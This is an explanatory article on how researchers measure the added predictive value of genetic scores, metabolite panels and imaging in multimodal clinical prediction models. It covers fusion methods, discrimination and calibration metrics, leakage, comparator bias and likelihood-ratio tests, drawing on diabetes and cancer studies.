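# Measuring what genomic, metabolomic and imaging data each contribute to multimodal clinical prediction models

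## What a multimodal clinical model is and what "contribution" can mean

A multimodal clinical model predicts a diagnosis or a future health event from several kinds of data about the same patient. Each kind of data is a modality, such as a genetic score, a panel of blood metabolites, a scan, or the ordinary clinical record of age, weight and standard blood tests. A unimodal model uses only one modality. Researchers combine modalities because clinicians already do so, and because a scan and a blood sample may reveal different things about the same disease. But a combined model costs more to build and run, so someone has to decide whether each test is worth including. To decide, they need to measure what each modality contributes, and people use the word "contribution" for at least four different quantities.

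The boundaries between modalities are partly a matter of convention. *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (Schouten, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2024) counts data as multimodal only if they come from different medical specialties, so a CT scan with biopsy slides qualifies but two kinds of MRI sequence do not. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts data by form: structured records, text, images, waveforms, video and "omics" (large-scale molecular measurements). Under this scheme, a genetic score and a protein panel count as one modality. Contribution is measured for each group the analyst defines, so the analyst has to define the groups first.

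### From a patient to a row of numbers

A 56-year-old woman without diabetes might want to know her risk of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. *Large-scale multi-omics enhance risk prediction for type 2 diabetes* (Xie, Herder and Schöttker, 2026) followed 42,840 similar people from UK Biobank, a British research cohort of about 500,000 adults. Its clinical baseline, a model built from data that routine care already collects, combined the Cambridge Diabetes Risk Score with HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. This model has eight inputs: age, sex, body mass index, family history, smoking, two kinds of medication and HbA1c.

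Her genome enters as a single number. Collister, Liu and Clifton (2022), in *Calculating Polygenic Risk Scores (PRS) in UK Biobank*, describe a polygenic score as an estimate of genetic risk that aggregates the effects of many common variants. UK Biobank's genotyping chip reads 825,927 variants. At variant i a person carries xᵢ = 0, 1 or 2 copies of the risk version, and earlier genetic studies supply a weight βᵢ, in the simplest case the logarithm of the odds ratio per copy. The score is then

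β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

The psoriasis study *Spatial distribution of residential environment, genetic susceptibility, and psoriasis* used m = 45 variants. Xie and colleagues used a diabetes score that sums over variants across the whole genome. It comes from a set of ready-made scores for 28 diseases and 25 traits, which Thompson, Wells and colleagues (2024) assessed in *A systematic evaluation of the performance and properties of the UK Biobank* release.

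A nuclear magnetic resonance machine returns 249 metabolite values from her blood sample, mostly for fats, fatty acids and amino acids. It measures 107 of these directly, and the other 142 are 61 composites and 81 ratios calculated from those measurements. Xie and colleagues kept 11 of the 249 values, which they had selected in earlier work with LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero.

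A scan contains millions of pixels, and what reaches the model depends on how researchers compress them. In *Abdominal MRI‐Derived Liver, Visceral Fat, and Pancreatic Phenotypes Improve Prediction*, Peng, Diao and colleagues (2026) reduced abdominal MRIs from 36,833 UK Biobank participants to seven numbers each: the volumes of the liver, the pancreas and two fat depots, the fat fractions of the liver and pancreas, and the fat content of muscle. Four of these seven measures remained after variable selection.

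Cancer researchers tend to compress their data less. Jennings, Broad and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Cancer Prognosis*, reviewed 48 studies that predicted survival from pathology slides together with molecular data. Most teams cut each digitised slide into small patches. About half then computed predefined features with image software, and the other half used features that a neural network had learned to extract. All 48 studies used gene expression, which measures how active each gene is in the tumour, and several grouped the genes into modules to reduce the number of inputs. Two of the reviewed models had 2,048 and 4,096 predictors.

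The number of features in a modality is a poor guide to how much it can add. The single polygenic score summarizes genetic studies of very many other people. A model may have to estimate weights for a few thousand slide features from a few hundred patients, so it can easily fit noise.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Fusion is the step that combines the modalities in one model. Early fusion joins the inputs at the start. In the diabetes model, for example, the eight clinical items, the polygenic score and the 11 metabolites form one row per person, which is the input to a single regression. Whether a model can use combinations of these inputs depends on its form, and a plain regression only adds up their separate effects. Al Marouf, Rokne and Alhajj (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Omics and Medical Imaging in Artificial Intelligence-Based Cancer Research*, warn that early fusion overfits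 easily when the joined row is long. Only 6% of the papers that Schouten and colleagues reviewed used early fusion, but their review included only deep neural networks and so left out regressions like the diabetes model.

Intermediate fusion gives each modality its own encoder, a network that turns the raw input into a short list of learned features. The model joins these lists and passes them to its final layers. During training, the prediction error flows back through the joint layers into every encoder, so the features extracted from the scan can adapt to what the blood data already supply. Of the reviewed papers, 79% used intermediate fusion, and most of those placed the lists end to end. This approach needs a lot of training data, and the resulting model's workings are hard to inspect. Jennings and colleagues call it "feature-level" fusion, while Al Marouf and colleagues classify much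 the same design as "hybrid".

Late fusion trains a separate model for each modality and combines only their predictions, using either a weighted average or a small second model. About 14% of the papers did this. It handles missing data well, because the blood model can still learn from patients who never had a scan. However, an average of separate risks cannot represent interactions between modalities, such as liver fat mattering more in people with a high genetic score, so an analyst will not find such a pattern in that model even if it exists in the patients.

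### AUC, C-index and calibration

Suppose a model assigns five people the following ten-year risks, and researchers observe all five for the full ten years.

| Person | Predicted risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | diabetes in year 6 |
| B | 10% | diabetes in year 2 |
| C | 20% | no diabetes |
| D | 5% | no diabetes |
| E | 2% | no diabetes |

To calculate the AUC (area under the curve), we pair each person who fell ill with each person who did not. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the model gave the person who fell ill the higher risk. Of the six pairs here, the model ranks five correctly and the pair B and C wrongly, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The C-index also accounts for when people fell ill. It adds the pair A and B, which the model ranks wrongly because B fell ill first but had the lower predicted risk, so the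 C-index is 5/7, or 0.71.

The AUC and the C-index depend only on the order of the predicted risks. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. The model is poorly calibrated, since its average predicted risk is 13% but 40% of the group developed diabetes. Tripling every risk would bring the average to about 40% without changing the AUC or the C-index. Peng and colleagues' models were well calibrated, predicting seven-year diabetes risks of 1.48% and 1.49% when the observed risk was 1.52%. A doctor who treats patients above a risk threshold needs both accurate ranking and good calibration, yet only four of the 48 cancer studies that Jennings and colleagues reviewed checked calibration.

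### Four questions in one word

Someone who asks how much the scan contributed may want to know any of the following:

- Do the scans hold predictive information that the other modalities lack?
- How much does this particular trained model rely on the scan?
- Do the scan and the other modalities matter jointly, so that the meaning of one depends on the other?
- Is the scan worth doing for patients?

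Researchers usually approach the question about information by measuring added value, which is the gain in performance on patients not used for training when a modality is added to a stated set of others. The gain depends heavily on that set. In Peng and colleagues' study, MRI measurements alone reached a C-index of 0.792, far above chance. Adding them to the clinical baseline raised its C-index from 0.820 to 0.849, a gain of 0.029. Statistical tests are needed to judge whether a gain like this is larger than chance would produce.

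Baselines with the same name can perform differently in different studies. The Cambridge score with HbA1c reached 0.862 in Xie and colleagues' data and 0.820 in Peng and colleagues'. The imaging participants were about seven years older on average, and Peng and colleagues entered the published score as a single number, while Xie and colleagues re-estimated the weight of every item. A gain of 0.02 in one study is therefore hard to compare with a gain of 0.03 in the other.

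Reliance is how much a particular trained model's output changes when someone removes or replaces a modality. It can differ greatly from added value, as an artificial example shows. Suppose a scan measures liver fat and a blood marker tracks liver fat perfectly, so that after standardising, both tests give a person the same value z. Each test alone reaches an AUC of, say, 0.80, and so do the two together. Dropping either test therefore leaves the AUC at 0.80, while dropping both reduces it to 0.50, the level of chance.

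Three different models could be built from these tests: blood + scan, 2 × blood, and 3 × blood − scan. All three give every patient the same score, 2z, so they are equally accurate. Replacing the scan with its average, which is zero, changes their scores to z, 2z and 3z respectively. A researcher who inspected only one model could therefore report that the scan is important, irrelevant or even protective, depending on the model.

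Each of the three models is a sum of separate effects, so none contains an interaction, the part of a model's output that no such sum can reproduce. Markers can also be informative only in combination. If a disease affects everyone with exactly one of two markers abnormal and no one else, and each marker is abnormal in half the population independently of the other, then neither marker predicts the disease alone, but together they predict it perfectly. In information theory, the overlap between the duplicated tests is called redundancy, and the information available only from the two markers together is called synergy. Ranking unimodal models by their AUC would overrate the duplicated tests and discard the pair of markers.

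Whether a test is worth doing depends as much on its price and the circumstances as on the information it adds. If two tests give identical signals, the sensible choice is the cheaper one, presumably the blood marker. Peng and colleagues judge that abdominal MRI is unlikely to be justified as a stand-alone screening test for diabetes, but they see a use for scans that patients have already had for other reasons, even though the added value is the same in both settings. Waist circumference, which takes only a tape measure, is another alternative, and it raised their baseline performance by 0.011.

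In a similar check by Xie and colleagues, the polygenic score raised the clinical baseline by 0.008 and the metabolites raised it by 0.006. Adding blood pressure and a set of routine blood tests, which many clinics have on file, raised the baseline from 0.862 to 0.875, more than either of the newer tests did alone. The polygenic score was almost uncorrelated with the metabolites and proteins in the same study, so a modality can be quite distinct from the others and still add little.

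### What an average gain leaves open

In the field's best-known estimate, Schouten and colleagues reviewed 432 papers from 2018 to 2024 and reported that multimodal models beat unimodal ones by an average of 6.2 percentage points of AUC, equivalent to a rise from 0.800 to 0.862. Yang and colleagues found a smaller advantage in intensive care, a relative gain of 4.4% over the best single modality across 61 studies (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 5.7), or about 3.5 points from a starting AUC of 0.80. Published fused models clearly tend to score higher, and 69 of the 73 intensive-care studies that made the comparison favoured fusion. In the two diabetes studies, no set of new measurements raised the C-index of the clinical baseline with HbA1c by more than 0.029.

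Schouten and colleagues computed the 6.2-point average from only 48 of the 432 papers in their review. They chose three or four per organ system from those that clearly described a comparison with a unimodal model. Of the full 432, 72% reported an improvement, 5% found no notable improvement and 22% made no comparison. Authors rarely tested their gains for significance, and in 82% of the studies they did not validate the model on an outside dataset. Teams whose extra modality did not help may well have published less often or left out the comparison, and the average cannot correct for that.

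A performance gain also has to be attributed to the right modality. The review highlights a prostate cancer model that reached an AUC of 0.837, against 0.779 for pathology images alone, and a COVID-19 model that reached 0.854, against 0.770 for chest X-rays alone. Both models added clinical variables to the images, so the gains measure what cheap clinical data add to an image. A hospital deciding whether to buy the imaging model needs to know what the image adds to clinical data. Jennings and colleagues found one such comparison in which a survival model using clinical data alone reached a C-index of 0.809, higher than the 0.787 reached by the version that fused slides with several kinds of molecular data.

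Their review also found that most gains over unimodal models were modest. They suggest that slides and molecular data may carry largely overlapping signals, though noisy processing could hide a real benefit. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence for predicting pathological complete response to neoadjuvant therapy* pooled breast cancer studies and found an AUC of 0.77 for 11 unimodal studies and 0.80 for nine multimodal ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.337). This is weak evidence against fusion, since the meta-analysis compares different studies on different patients and is too small to exclude a gain of six points. It does show that little remains certain when models are compared across papers instead of within each team's own. More reviews of the same literature will not help much either, since Al Marouf and colleagues rated 13 of the 21 cancer reviews they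 examined as critically low in quality.

Even a flawless average would measure only added value. A higher AUC does not show which inputs a model relies on, as the three liver-fat models demonstrate. It also does not show that modalities matter jointly, because simply averaging the predictions of two separately trained models can give a higher AUC than either model alone.

Yang and colleagues caution that better discrimination may not help patients unless the prediction is linked to a decision. Of the 86 intensive-care studies they collected, 44 predicted death, and only four predicted the need for a specific intervention such as dialysis or drugs to support blood pressure.

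## Building the models to compare

To find out what a scan adds, someone has to build models with and without it and compare them on new patients. With k modalities there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible combinations, so clinical data, pathology slides and MRI make seven models: three unimodal models, three pairs and one full model. The added value of MRI is the difference between two of these, for example the full model and the pair that lacks MRI. The difference is only informative if the two models differ in nothing except MRI, and most of the work goes into making sure of that:

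1. Write down the clinical baseline before seeing any results.
2. Train every combination on the same patients, with the same division into training and test patients.
3. Spend the same effort on tuning each model.
4. Use only training patients to decide which features to keep, how to fill in missing values and how to scale the inputs.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random starting point.
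6. Test all the finished models at a hospital that supplied no training data.

Most teams do steps 2 to 5 by cross-validation. They divide the patients into, say, five groups called folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set.

The 48 cancer survival studies that Jennings and colleagues reviewed mostly fell short of this. All 48 used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection of slides and molecular data from over 11,000 patients with 33 types of cancer. Thirty-four compared their fused model with a unimodal one, and the fused model performed better in all but one. But only 15 of the 48 fused models used any clinical variables, so the other 33 cannot show what slides and genes add to a patient's age and tumour stage. The reviewers used the PROBAST+AI checklist to rate the risk of bias in each study's analysis, which they judged high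 in 45 studies and unclear in the other three. None of the 48 justified its sample size, 26 did not give the number of deaths, and only four checked calibration. Five studies tested their fused model on outside data, where the C-index ranged from 0.583 to 0.778.

The many studies in which fusion models performed best are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly all the teams trained on the same patients. The hospitals that contributed to the atlas prepared slides and sequenced tumours in different ways, and a model can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. This artefact could raise the measured performance of every model in the review.

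The one exception is MultiSurv, the neural network Vale-Silva and Rohr (2021) built in *Long-term cancer survival prediction using multimodal deep learning*. Adding five modalities lowered its C-index from 0.809 on clinical data alone to 0.787. Jennings and colleagues list the fused version as slides plus molecular data, but the original results show that it also received the clinical data.

### What belongs in the clinical baseline

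The baseline should contain everything a doctor would know at the moment of prediction, and nothing learned later. If it leaves out something doctors know, the new modality can seem to add information when it only recovers what they already knew. MultiSurv's ten clinical variables did much better than gene expression (0.758) or slides (0.569), whereas an earlier team working with the same atlas had found microRNA, a class of small molecules that regulate genes, more informative than clinical data. Vale-Silva and Rohr think the earlier team's clinical model was weak because it used only four variables (race, age, sex and tumour grade). It omitted tumour stage and cancer type, which were among the three most informative variables in Vale-Silva and Rohr's own simpler models.

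A baseline can also be too strong. If it includes information from after the time of prediction, every other modality looks less useful than it is. MultiSurv, for example, measures survival from diagnosis, but its clinical variables include drug and radiation treatment, which doctors usually decide on later.

It isn't always obvious which data count as clinical, either. *CHIMERA Challenge* (Spaans, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition to predict when prostate cancer returns after surgery. Competitors received MRI scans, slides of the removed prostate and 13 clinical variables for each patient. Ten of the 13 were pathologists' findings, such as the Gleason grade, a measure of how abnormal the tumour looks under a microscope. The clinical model therefore already included an expert's reading of the slides.

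Six teams entered the final test on 149 patients. The top three used only clinical variables and reached C-indices of 0.740, 0.729 and 0.728. Two teams that used all three modalities scored 0.720 and 0.715, and a team that combined clinical variables with slides scored 0.689. No team got a visible benefit from adding images to the pathologists' findings, but the comparison was not controlled. Each team used its own methods, and one of the fused entries also trained on 508 slides from another dataset. A gap of 0.02 is also small given that only 45 of the test patients had a recurrence.

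The images were still informative. When the organisers had teams retrain their fused models without the pathologists' variables, the C-index fell by 0.04 at most, so the networks could recover much of the same information from the images. The clinical-only models fell to between 0.50 and 0.56 when the organisers replaced those variables with random values. Spaans and colleagues conclude that fused models are more robust, but the two experiments aren't equivalent, because only the fused models could adapt by retraining. The experiments do show that how much the images add depends on the setting. For a hospital whose pathologists grade every tumour, the right baseline includes the grade. Where no pathologist is available, the baseline can't include the grade, and slides would probably add a lot.

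### Which patients to include

Comparing models on the same patients usually means keeping only those who have data for every modality. Vale-Silva and Rohr instead trained their unimodal models on different sets of patients, with 11,081 for the clinical model and 8,376 for the slide model, so some of the gap between the two models' scores could come from the difference in patients.

But keeping only complete cases can leave an unrepresentative group. The CHIMERA organisers started with 819 patients and excluded 552, because a scan was missing or incomplete or because they could not reliably link the anonymous records. Patients who have had every test may be fitter than the rest, or their doctors may have been more worried about them, so a gain measured in this group may not hold for other patients. Jennings and colleagues found that teams routinely dropped patients with incomplete data and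 almost never checked whether the data were missing at random. Only four of the 48 studies could handle a missing modality without excluding the patient, and all four reported lower accuracy when a modality was missing.

I would not treat either choice of patients as sufficient.

A team can avoid the problem by training the clinical baseline twice. One version, trained only on the complete cases, isolates the effect of adding a modality. The second version, trained on every eligible patient, is the model a hospital would use if it did without the scan. In CHIMERA, the second version could have been trained on up to three times as many patients, which alone might offset a small gain from imaging.

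### Equal effort for every model

Every model has settings to choose, such as how far to compress the inputs or how fast a network learns. In *Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings*, Song, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2025) show how much these choices matter. They took 7,982 patients with 32 types of cancer from the atlas and ran their slides, gene expression and written pathology reports through foundation models, which are large networks that other groups had already trained on huge datasets. Each network returned an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its input. They then compressed each embedding further and used it in a standard survival regression.

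The slides scored 0.596 when their embeddings were compressed to four numbers and 0.754 with 256 numbers. Replacing one gene-expression network with another raised that modality's score from 0.637 to 0.753, and using a language model to summarise the pathology reports beforehand raised the text score from 0.694 to 0.752. Each of these gains is larger than the 0.046 that all three modalities together added to the clinical baseline. If a team spends much more time on its fused network than on its unimodal ones, much of the gain it reports may come from the extra work.

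Putting more effort into one modality than another can also distort their ranking. Chang, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Synergy vs. Noise*, used the 95 CHIMERA training patients to study the effect of adding a weak modality to a strong one. They tried 16 ways of turning slides into features, with C-indices from 0.65 to 0.79, and kept the best. For MRI they tried two, and both scored about 0.55. *ModalSurv* (2025), which describes a fused model built for the CHIMERA competition, reports 0.682 from the same patients' MRI scans. That model used several types of MRI sequence, while Chang and colleagues used one, which may explain part of the difference.

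### Keeping test patients out of training

Leakage occurs when information about the test patients reaches the model during training. Feature selection is the most dangerous source of leakage. If 20,000 genes have nothing to do with survival, the gene most correlated with it among 100 patients will still have a correlation of about 0.4 by chance. If researchers pick the best genes using all 100 patients and only then divide them into folds, these chance correlations hold in the test folds too, and a model built on noise appears to predict well. The effect disappears if they pick the genes again for each split, using only the training folds.

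One colon cancer study in the review by Jennings and colleagues had 199 patients, of whom 32 died. It began with 20,344 candidate predictors, kept 377 and reported a five-year AUC of 0.924. That score is hard to believe unless predictor selection clearly took place inside the training folds.

Scaling and filling in missing values usually leak less, because they don't use the outcome, but the same rule applies. To prevent leakage from tuning, researchers can use nested cross-validation, which runs a second cross-validation inside the training folds to choose the settings and uses the outer test fold only for the final score. Chang and colleagues chose their slide features by scores on the same folds they used for their reported results, so their slide result and any fused result that uses those features are probably somewhat too high.

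Some leaks come from outside the analysis:

- Flack, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Fusion for Survival Prediction in Cancer Patients*, found many duplicate records in the public files they used, with the same patient saved at different times. They removed the duplicates, which could otherwise have landed in both the training and the test set.
- A foundation model may already have seen the test patients. Song and colleagues chose networks whose developers had not trained them on the atlas.
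- Some CHIMERA patients also appeared in an older public dataset. The organisers put those patients only in the training set.
- A clinical file may contain the answer. CHIMERA's recorded the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) at recurrence, which exists only for patients whose cancer came back, so the organisers hid it at test time.

A polygenic score can leak in the same way if the genetic study that supplied its weights included the test patients.

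In late fusion, the second model, which combines the separate risk scores, should learn from scores for patients that the first models did not train on. An overfitted slide model predicts very well on its own training patients, so a second model that learns only from those scores will give it too much weight. Song and colleagues fitted their second model on training patients' scores, which doesn't inflate the test result but may give the modalities the wrong weights. Flack and colleagues instead set the weights using held-out patients, and found that rotating through five held-out groups rather than using one raised the C-index by 0.009 to 0.016, depending on the weighting method.

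### Four clinical variables beside 192,958 gene measurements

In Flack and colleagues' data on all cancer types, the clinical record supplied four numbers per patient and gene expression supplied 192,958. Early fusion puts them all in one row. To limit overfitting, a regression typically adds a penalty on the size of its weights, such as

λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₚ²)

The same penalty λ applies to every input. A λ large enough to suppress nearly 200,000 noisy gene weights also shrinks the weights for age and stage, while one small enough to preserve those two weights lets the model fit noise in the gene data. Either way, the clinical variables lose influence for reasons unrelated to how informative they are.

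Neural networks can have a similar problem. When Flack and colleagues gave their early-fusion network a fourth modality with more inputs than the first three combined, its C-index dropped sharply, and adding further modalities never raised it above that of the best unimodal model. They think the likely cause was the difference in the number of inputs.

Researchers can give each modality its own penalty, compress all modalities to a similar length, or use late fusion, where each modality contributes a single risk score however many inputs it has. Even at equal length, one modality can still crowd out another. MultiSurv turns each modality into 512 numbers and keeps the largest value across modalities at each position, so a large but noisy value from the slides can displace a useful one from the clinical record. This might be why the six-modality version did worse than clinical data alone,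 although Vale-Silva and Rohr tried other ways of combining the numbers and found no improvement. In principle the network could have ignored the five extra modalities and matched the clinical-only score of 0.809. Its failure to do so is a fitting problem, and is only weak evidence that those modalities lack useful information.

### Choosing the comparator

A fused model has to beat both the best unimodal model and the clinical baseline to show that it predicts better than any single modality and that the new tests improve on what doctors already have. The clinical baseline is often the best unimodal model, as in MultiSurv, but in Flack and colleagues' data on all cancers the best single modality was DNA methylation, a chemical marking that affects gene activity. Beating a weaker unimodal model, such as one that uses slides alone when the clinical record does better, doesn't show either kind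 of improvement.

Picking the best unimodal model by its test score tends to overstate its performance, which biases the comparison against the fused model. Suppose three unimodal models all have a true C-index of 0.70, and sampling error shifts each test score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the three scores will average about 0.725. A fused model with a true C-index of 0.72 would then score lower, on average, than the chosen unimodal model, even though the fused model is better.

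In practice the bias often favours fusion, because teams try many fused designs. If eight designs all have a true C-index of 0.70, the best will average about 0.743 by chance, and so appear to beat even the highest-scoring unimodal model by nearly 0.02. Models tested on the same patients tend to make similar errors, so real biases are smaller than in this example. Yang and colleagues found a 4.4% relative gain from fusion in their intensive-care review. They took the best unimodal and best fused scores from each study, so both biases could be present in their average.

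The solution is to choose both models using the training folds and then test each once. CHIMERA enforced something close to this by allowing teams up to five submissions on a validation set of 23 patients but only one on the test set. Five of the six final entries scored lower on the test set than on the validation set, and the winner's score fell from 0.818 to 0.740.

### When a weak modality joins

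Chang and colleagues and the *ModalSurv* team each trained all seven models on the same 95 prostate patients. These are their average C-indices in cross-validation:

| Inputs | Chang and colleagues | *ModalSurv* |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 0.804 | 0.843 |
| Slides | 0.794 | 0.846 |
| MRI | 0.558 | 0.682 |
| Clinical + slides | 0.835 | 0.891 |
| Clinical + MRI | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| Slides + MRI | 0.750 | 0.804 |
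| All three | 0.800 | 0.833 |

In both columns, the model that combines clinical data and slides scores higher than the models that use either alone, and adding MRI to any model lowers its score. Chang and colleagues conclude that weak modalities add noise and that researchers should test each modality alone, then fuse only the strong ones.

The first half of this seems right, since only 27 of the 95 patients had a recurrence, which is very little data for a model to learn to ignore a useless input. The advice to screen modalities by their solo performance is less convincing. Flack and colleagues simulated the late fusion of two risk scores, one with a C-index of 0.59 and the other with 0.55. When the scores were uncorrelated, adding the weaker one raised the C-index by 0.015. When their correlation was 0.5, adding it didn't help at any weight. The value of a weak modality therefore depends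 on how much it overlaps with the others, which its solo score doesn't measure. Solo scores would also miss markers that are informative only in combination. It is safer to measure what each modality adds to the others inside the training folds, and to use that to decide which to keep.

The scores are also noisy. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the C-index varied between test folds with a standard deviation of about 0.10, three times the gain of 0.031 from adding slides to clinical data. Both teams repeated their cross-validation with ten random seeds, which averages out some of the luck in training, but more seeds can't make up for having only 27 recurrences. Using the same folds and seeds for all seven models also helps, because a difficult fold then lowers every model's score, so the differences between models vary less than the scores themselves. A statistical test is still needed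 to determine whether a difference exceeds chance.

### Testing on new patients

The model that had scored 0.891 with clinical data plus slides scored only 0.645 on CHIMERA's 23 validation patients, while the *ModalSurv* team's clinical-only model scored 0.818. The validation scores on the leaderboard are all multiples of 1/121, so there were apparently 121 pairs of patients to rank. The clinical model ranked 99 of them correctly and the fused model 78. This is weak evidence because the set had only seven recurrences, but the team acted on it, submitted the clinical model and won. As a result, their fused model was never scored on the 149 test patients.

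In the competition's bladder cancer task, the team did submit a fused model, again combining clinical data with slides. It had scored 0.733 in cross-validation, below the 0.749 for clinical data alone. On the test set it fell to 0.574, while the best clinical-only entry scored 0.683. The team blames overfitting to small samples, and suggests that the clinical variables did well because some of them, such as grade and stage, already summarize several kinds of test.

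The hidden prostate patients came from the same two Dutch hospitals as the training patients, so even this test was easier than one at another site. *ModalSurv*'s drop is not unusual. In *Artificial intelligence meets small cell lung cancer*, a model that combined clinical data with slides predicted long-term survival with an AUC of 0.744 in the original cohort, compared with 0.728 for clinical data alone. The combined model's AUC was 0.604 in an outside cohort. A team testing a fused model at another site should also test the unimodal models and the clinical baseline there. All of them may perform worse, and the added value depends on whether the fused model still outperforms the others.

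### Where fusion won

The clearest gains come from larger samples and late fusion, though all were measured within The Cancer Genome Atlas. Song and colleagues used a baseline of five clinical variables (age, sex, race, ethnicity and cancer type), which reached a C-index of 0.747. Gene expression, slides and report text scored 0.750, 0.754 and 0.752 on their own, so none did much better than the baseline. Fusing all the inputs raised the score to 0.793, a gain of 0.046 over the clinical baseline and 0.039 over the best single modality.

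Song and colleagues describe the modalities as additive and non-redundant. Their scores support a weaker claim:

| Modality | Gain when added to the clinical baseline | Gain when added last |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Slides | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Report text | 0.024 | 0.011 |

The gains in C-index from adding each modality to the baseline separately sum to 0.070, but adding all three together raises it by only 0.046. Some of the shortfall may arise because the C-index gets harder to raise as it approaches 1, but the modalities probably also contain some of the same information. A hospital that already had two of them would gain about 0.01 from adding the third.

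The baseline also left out tumour stage. Pathology reports often describe how far a tumour has spread, so the benefit attributed to the text may come from information a doctor already has. With its ten clinical variables alone, which included stage, MultiSurv reached a C-index of 0.809, higher than any result from Song and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different test patients and slightly different versions of the C-index, and MultiSurv had the advantage of treatment variables.

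Mixing 32 cancers makes prediction look easier than it is, because some cancers are much deadlier than others. Cancer type alone scored 0.737. Within a single cancer type, where these differences can't help, the fused model still beat the best single modality in seven of the eight most common cancers, by 0.014 to 0.072. The exception was thyroid cancer, where demographic data alone scored 0.885 and the fused model scored 0.787.

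Flack and colleagues found a smaller gain in 522 patients with lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer. Late fusion of six modalities raised the C-index by 0.027 over clinical data alone, from 0.646 to 0.674, while early fusion of the same inputs raised it by only 0.007. They also cite an earlier late-fusion method that beat the best single modality in 25 of 33 datasets. Adding gene expression to clinical data also improved MultiSurv modestly, by 0.013 to 0.822. But that pair was the best of nine combinations that Vale-Silva and Rohr list, and its confidence interval overlaps with that of the clinical model.

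Across all cancer types, Flack and colleagues' fused model scored 0.753, 0.042 higher than DNA methylation alone. Their clinical data for this task included age, sex, race and stage, but not cancer type. Song and colleagues got 0.747 from cancer type and four demographic variables, so much of what the molecular data added to Flack and colleagues' model may have been information about cancer type.

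## Testing whether a modality adds predictive information

When a fused model beats its clinical baseline by 0.02 in C-index, the difference may be due to chance, and even a real improvement may be too small to change anyone's treatment. Analysts use different tests for these two possibilities. In a hypothetical example that illustrates most of these tests, a team has clinical data on 1,000 patients, 80 of whom develop a disease, and a metabolite score for each patient. Other researchers estimated the score's weights in a different cohort. The team fits a logistic regression to the clinical variables, then refits it with the score added.

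| Invented example | Clinical baseline | Baseline + metabolite score |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −245.0 | −238.7 |
| True positives at a 10% risk threshold | 60 | 62 |
| False positives at a 10% risk threshold | 240 | 231 |

All the tests below take the choice of baseline as given.

### The likelihood-ratio test

The log-likelihood measures how much probability a model gave to what actually happened. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% contributes ln 0.2 = −1.61 if she falls ill and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if she stays well, and the sum over all patients is the model's log-likelihood. The two regressions are nested, meaning that the larger one turns into the smaller one when the score's coefficient is zero. Adding a variable therefore never lowers the log-likelihood, even if the variable is pure noise. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the rise is larger than noise would produce.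 Its statistic is

2 × (log L_full − log L_baseline)

If the new modality adds nothing, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom per added coefficient. In the example, the statistic is 2 × 6.3 = 12.6 with one degree of freedom, which gives p ≈ 0.0004, so the score almost certainly contains information that the clinical variables lack.

The significance of a rise in log-likelihood depends heavily on how many coefficients the modality adds. A useless coefficient raises the log-likelihood by about 0.5 on average, so adding many variables produces a large rise even if none of them predicts the outcome. If the team had entered 11 metabolites separately and seen the same rise, the p-value would have been 0.32. Using a single score avoids this problem, but only if its weights come from other patients. A score trained on the same 1,000 people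 has already been fitted to their outcomes, so testing it on one degree of freedom would make noise look significant.

The test also needs enough patients. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, simulated adding a useless marker to 15 existing ones. With 90 patients, 30 of them positive, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false positive 10.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 960 patients, the rate was 5.5%. Many of the cancer datasets in the previous section had about 30 events, so their p-values may be unreliable.

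Penalised regressions and neural networks don't maximise the likelihood over a fixed number of free coefficients, so the chi-squared distribution used in the likelihood-ratio test doesn't apply to them. A team can still use the test by having the network produce a single score for patients whose data weren't used to develop it, then adding that score to an unpenalised regression on those patients.

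### A modality with hundreds of variables

Often no externally trained score exists, and the scan arrives as hundreds of measurements. Jin, Wu and Li (2026), in *Inference on the Significance of Modalities in Multimodal Generalized Linear Models*, extend the likelihood-ratio test to this case. They define the information that modality m adds to all the others as

H = 2E[KL(p(y | all) ‖ p(y | all but m))]

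Here p(y | all) is the distribution of the outcome given every modality, and p(y | all but m) is its distribution without m. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose a patient's risk is 30% given all the data and 20% without the scan. The divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8), which is about 0.028. H is twice the average of this divergence over patients. H is never negative, and it is zero if the modality doesn't change anyone's risk.

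The estimate is the likelihood-ratio statistic divided by the number of patients:

Ĥ = (2/n) × (log L_full − log L_without m)

For the invented metabolite score, H is 12.6/1,000 = 0.0126. Jin and colleagues also convert H to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula 1 − exp(−H). The result resembles the share of variation explained in a linear regression, and is about 1.3% for the metabolite score.

The method first tests each variable on its own against the outcome and discards the weak ones. It then fits the full model with a penalty on the surviving variables from the other modalities but not on those from modality m, because shrinking m's coefficients would bias the estimate. The model is then refitted without m. It can be proved that n × Ĥ approximately follows a non-central chi-squared distribution, which is a chi-squared distribution shifted upwards by the true effect. The 95% confidence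 interval contains the values of H that are compatible with the observed statistic. In the invented example, it runs from about 0.0025 to 0.030, so the added information is clearly above zero but its size is uncertain by a factor of 12.

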